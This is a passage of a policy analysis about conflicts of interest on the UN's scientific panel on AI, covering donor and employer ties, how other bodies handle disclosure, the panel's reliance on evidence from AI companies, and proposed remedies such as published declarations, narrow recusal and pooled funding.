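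Virginia Dignum, one of the five, sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel. She therefore had some stake in its success, which makes it harder to attribute the criticism to hostility.

### Ties and influence

The criticism became sharper in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation for a British news site, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it had assessed. The UN reportedly acknowledged conflicts of interest. Until then, its public answer had been that disclosure and having members serve in a personal capacity help to keep the Panel impartial. A conflict of interest is a reason to favour one conclusion, so acknowledging one does not amount to admitting that anybody acted on it.

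The donor has confirmed one tie to Anthropic. Omidyar Network (2024) announced that, alongside the Ford and Nathan Cummings foundations, it had bought just under 50,000 Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Together the three invested $7.5 million, according to ImpactAlpha's *Omidyar Network, Kapor and SF foundations commit $25 million*. FTX's administrators were selling at about $30 a share, so the 50,000 shares were probably Omidyar's own portion, worth about $1.5 million at the time. Anthropic's value has risen greatly since. Omidyar still describes its work with the company in the present tense, which suggests that it has kept the shares.

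Omidyar Network combines a charitable foundation with a company that can make commercial investments, and it has not said which of the two owns its Anthropic shares. It is also hard to predict what a donor like this would want from the Panel, because it has a financial interest in Anthropic's success but its published priorities include "curbing the outsized power and influence of big tech".

Oweke counts four Panel members whose main job is at a large American technology company. Two of them are Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, whose posts are listed in CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*. Ties to a state can also create a conflict. Ukraine objected to Andrei Neznamov, who works for a Russian state bank, partly because of a possible conflict of interest, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly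 appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

Nobody has published evidence that any of these ties changed a finding. To show that, an investigator would need something like a draft whose criticism of Anthropic was softened after a donor or employee objected. The published reports alone are weak evidence either way. For example, the Panel's September brief criticised safety at OpenAI, which could reflect independence or favouritism toward Anthropic, since OpenAI is its main rival.

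Tech Policy Press, the magazine that published the Umeå critique, has itself received money from Omidyar Network, as its editor disclosed below the article. The article's contents were not what a reader would have expected from that funding.

### Disclosure rules elsewhere

Tucker and colleagues point out that other scientific bodies deal with conflicts of interest in quite different ways. The European Medicines Agency, which advises the EU on whether to approve drugs, is the most open. It publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, where a patient can check whether someone who assessed a drug has worked for its maker. The World Health Organization discloses its experts' interests before meetings and in reports. IPCC authors and officials declare theirs in confidence to a standing committee, under a policy that governments adopted after the glacier error.

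The IPCC's policy distinguishes a conflict of interest from a strong opinion. A scientist who has argued for years that climate change is dangerous has a conflict only if they stand to gain from the conclusion. The same distinction would help the UN's AI panel. For example, Yoshua Bengio's long-standing worry about advanced AI is an opinion, while his post as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit working on safer AI, is a professional interest, which the UN lists on its page about the members.

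The Panel's present system is closest to the IPCC's, because members declare their interests on forms that the public does not see. However, the resolution only requires disclosure. It does not create a committee to judge the declared interests or specify what should happen when a member has a conflict.

The EU chose a stricter rule for the scientific panel that advises it on its AI Act. Experts must show "independence from any provider of AI systems", according to *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL). This rule would have kept the four technology company employees off the UN's Panel. ICCL might still find the rule too weak, because its letter warns that AI companies also influence universities by funding them. A professor whose laboratory depends on a company's grants may be more reluctant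 to criticise it than an employee about to retire.

### When companies own the evidence

AI researchers need evidence that only developers hold, such as records of misuse and the training methods behind the newest models, whereas climate scientists can work without the oil industry. Barring company employees from the Panel would remove one source of bias, but the Panel would still depend on companies for evidence.

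Tucker and colleagues accuse the Panel of being inconsistent because its members warn that developers mostly assess their own models, yet the members rely on developers' benchmark scores and similar evidence to describe what the models can do. The criticism is fair, but the sources it covers differ greatly in quality. One example Tucker and colleagues give is an estimate of how quickly AI agents are becoming able to complete longer tasks. The best-known research of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit that runs its own tests. METR needs developers' cooperation to test some models early, but it does not sell models.

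The preliminary report's account of Anthropic's Mythos model is a harder case. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the personal security blog flyingpenguin, points out that the only source outside Anthropic was Mozilla, which was taking part in Anthropic's programme for using the model to find software flaws. The post calls this a "closed circle". Mozilla's evidence is better than that suggests, because Firefox's code is public and other programmers can inspect the fixes. Still, Mozilla was a partner in the programme and not an independent tester, and the Panel could have told readers so.

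Drug regulators have faced a similar problem for decades. The European Medicines Agency relies heavily on evidence from the companies that sell medicines, because they also run most of the trials. But a company needs approval to sell a new drug in the EU, and to get it must hand over its trial results, including unfavourable ones. Inspectors can also visit the trial sites. The Panel, by contrast, gets only what AI companies decide to publish and has no way of knowing what they left out.

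### Which remedies would help

The easiest improvement would be to publish members' declarations of interests, which already exist. The UN could leave out private details and give financial holdings in broad bands. Some experts might object, but more than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places, so the UN could probably find replacements. Publication would let readers judge whether a conflict of interest mattered without waiting for a journalist to find it, though it would not remove the conflict.

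Recusal works well at a drug agency because each decision concerns one product, so an expert with shares in its maker can sit out that decision. The Panel's findings, by contrast, usually affect the whole industry. A Microsoft employee should clearly step aside from a brief about OpenAI, because Microsoft owns a large part of it. A Google employee has the opposite conflict of interest, because Google competes with OpenAI. If both had to stay out of every discussion of advanced models, the Panel would lose the members who know most about how companies build them. A narrower rule would let them explain the technology and answer questions but keep them from drafting or agreeing on findings about their employer, its competitors or companies it has invested in.

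The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested another way to separate information from judgement. It recommended an industry advisory council of large developers, smaller firms and companies that use AI, which would tell the experts about new risks and trends but would not write the report. A second council would do the same for civil society. However, companies could still choose what to tell the experts.

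Pooling donations would weaken the link between a donor and a particular result. Suppose the Panel needed $2 million a year and four donors, including Germany, gave $500,000 each. If Germany paid specifically for the chapter on jobs, it could threaten to withdraw that chapter's funding. If the donations were pooled, Germany could not target a single chapter, but its departure would still cut the budget by a quarter. With 20 equal donors, losing one would cut the budget by only 5%. The pool therefore needs many contributors, or a reserve large enough to finish the current report after one leaves.

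Companies could also pay for assessments jointly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pool money for outside tests of their models, and cites the collapse of the energy company Enron as a warning about auditors who depend on the firm they audit. A joint fund would make it difficult for one company to reward a tester for favorable results, but the companies share an interest in mild conclusions and could all stop paying at once. A levy required by law would be safer. For the Panel itself, the suspicion created by company money would outweigh the benefit, because the sums it needs are small enough for governments to provide.

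None of these measures would give the Panel the evidence it lacks. Confidential access to company data would help its members understand the technology, but readers could not check conclusions based on secret documents, and a company could make silence a condition of access. Governments would do better to require developers to let national AI institutes and independent researchers test their models and publish the results. The Panel could then use those results as existing research, without a change to its mandate.

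Such laws will take time, and the countries where most developers are based would have to pass them. Before the next annual report in May 2027, the Panel could at least state beside each claim about what a model can do who ran the test, who paid for it, and whether anyone outside the developer had repeated it.
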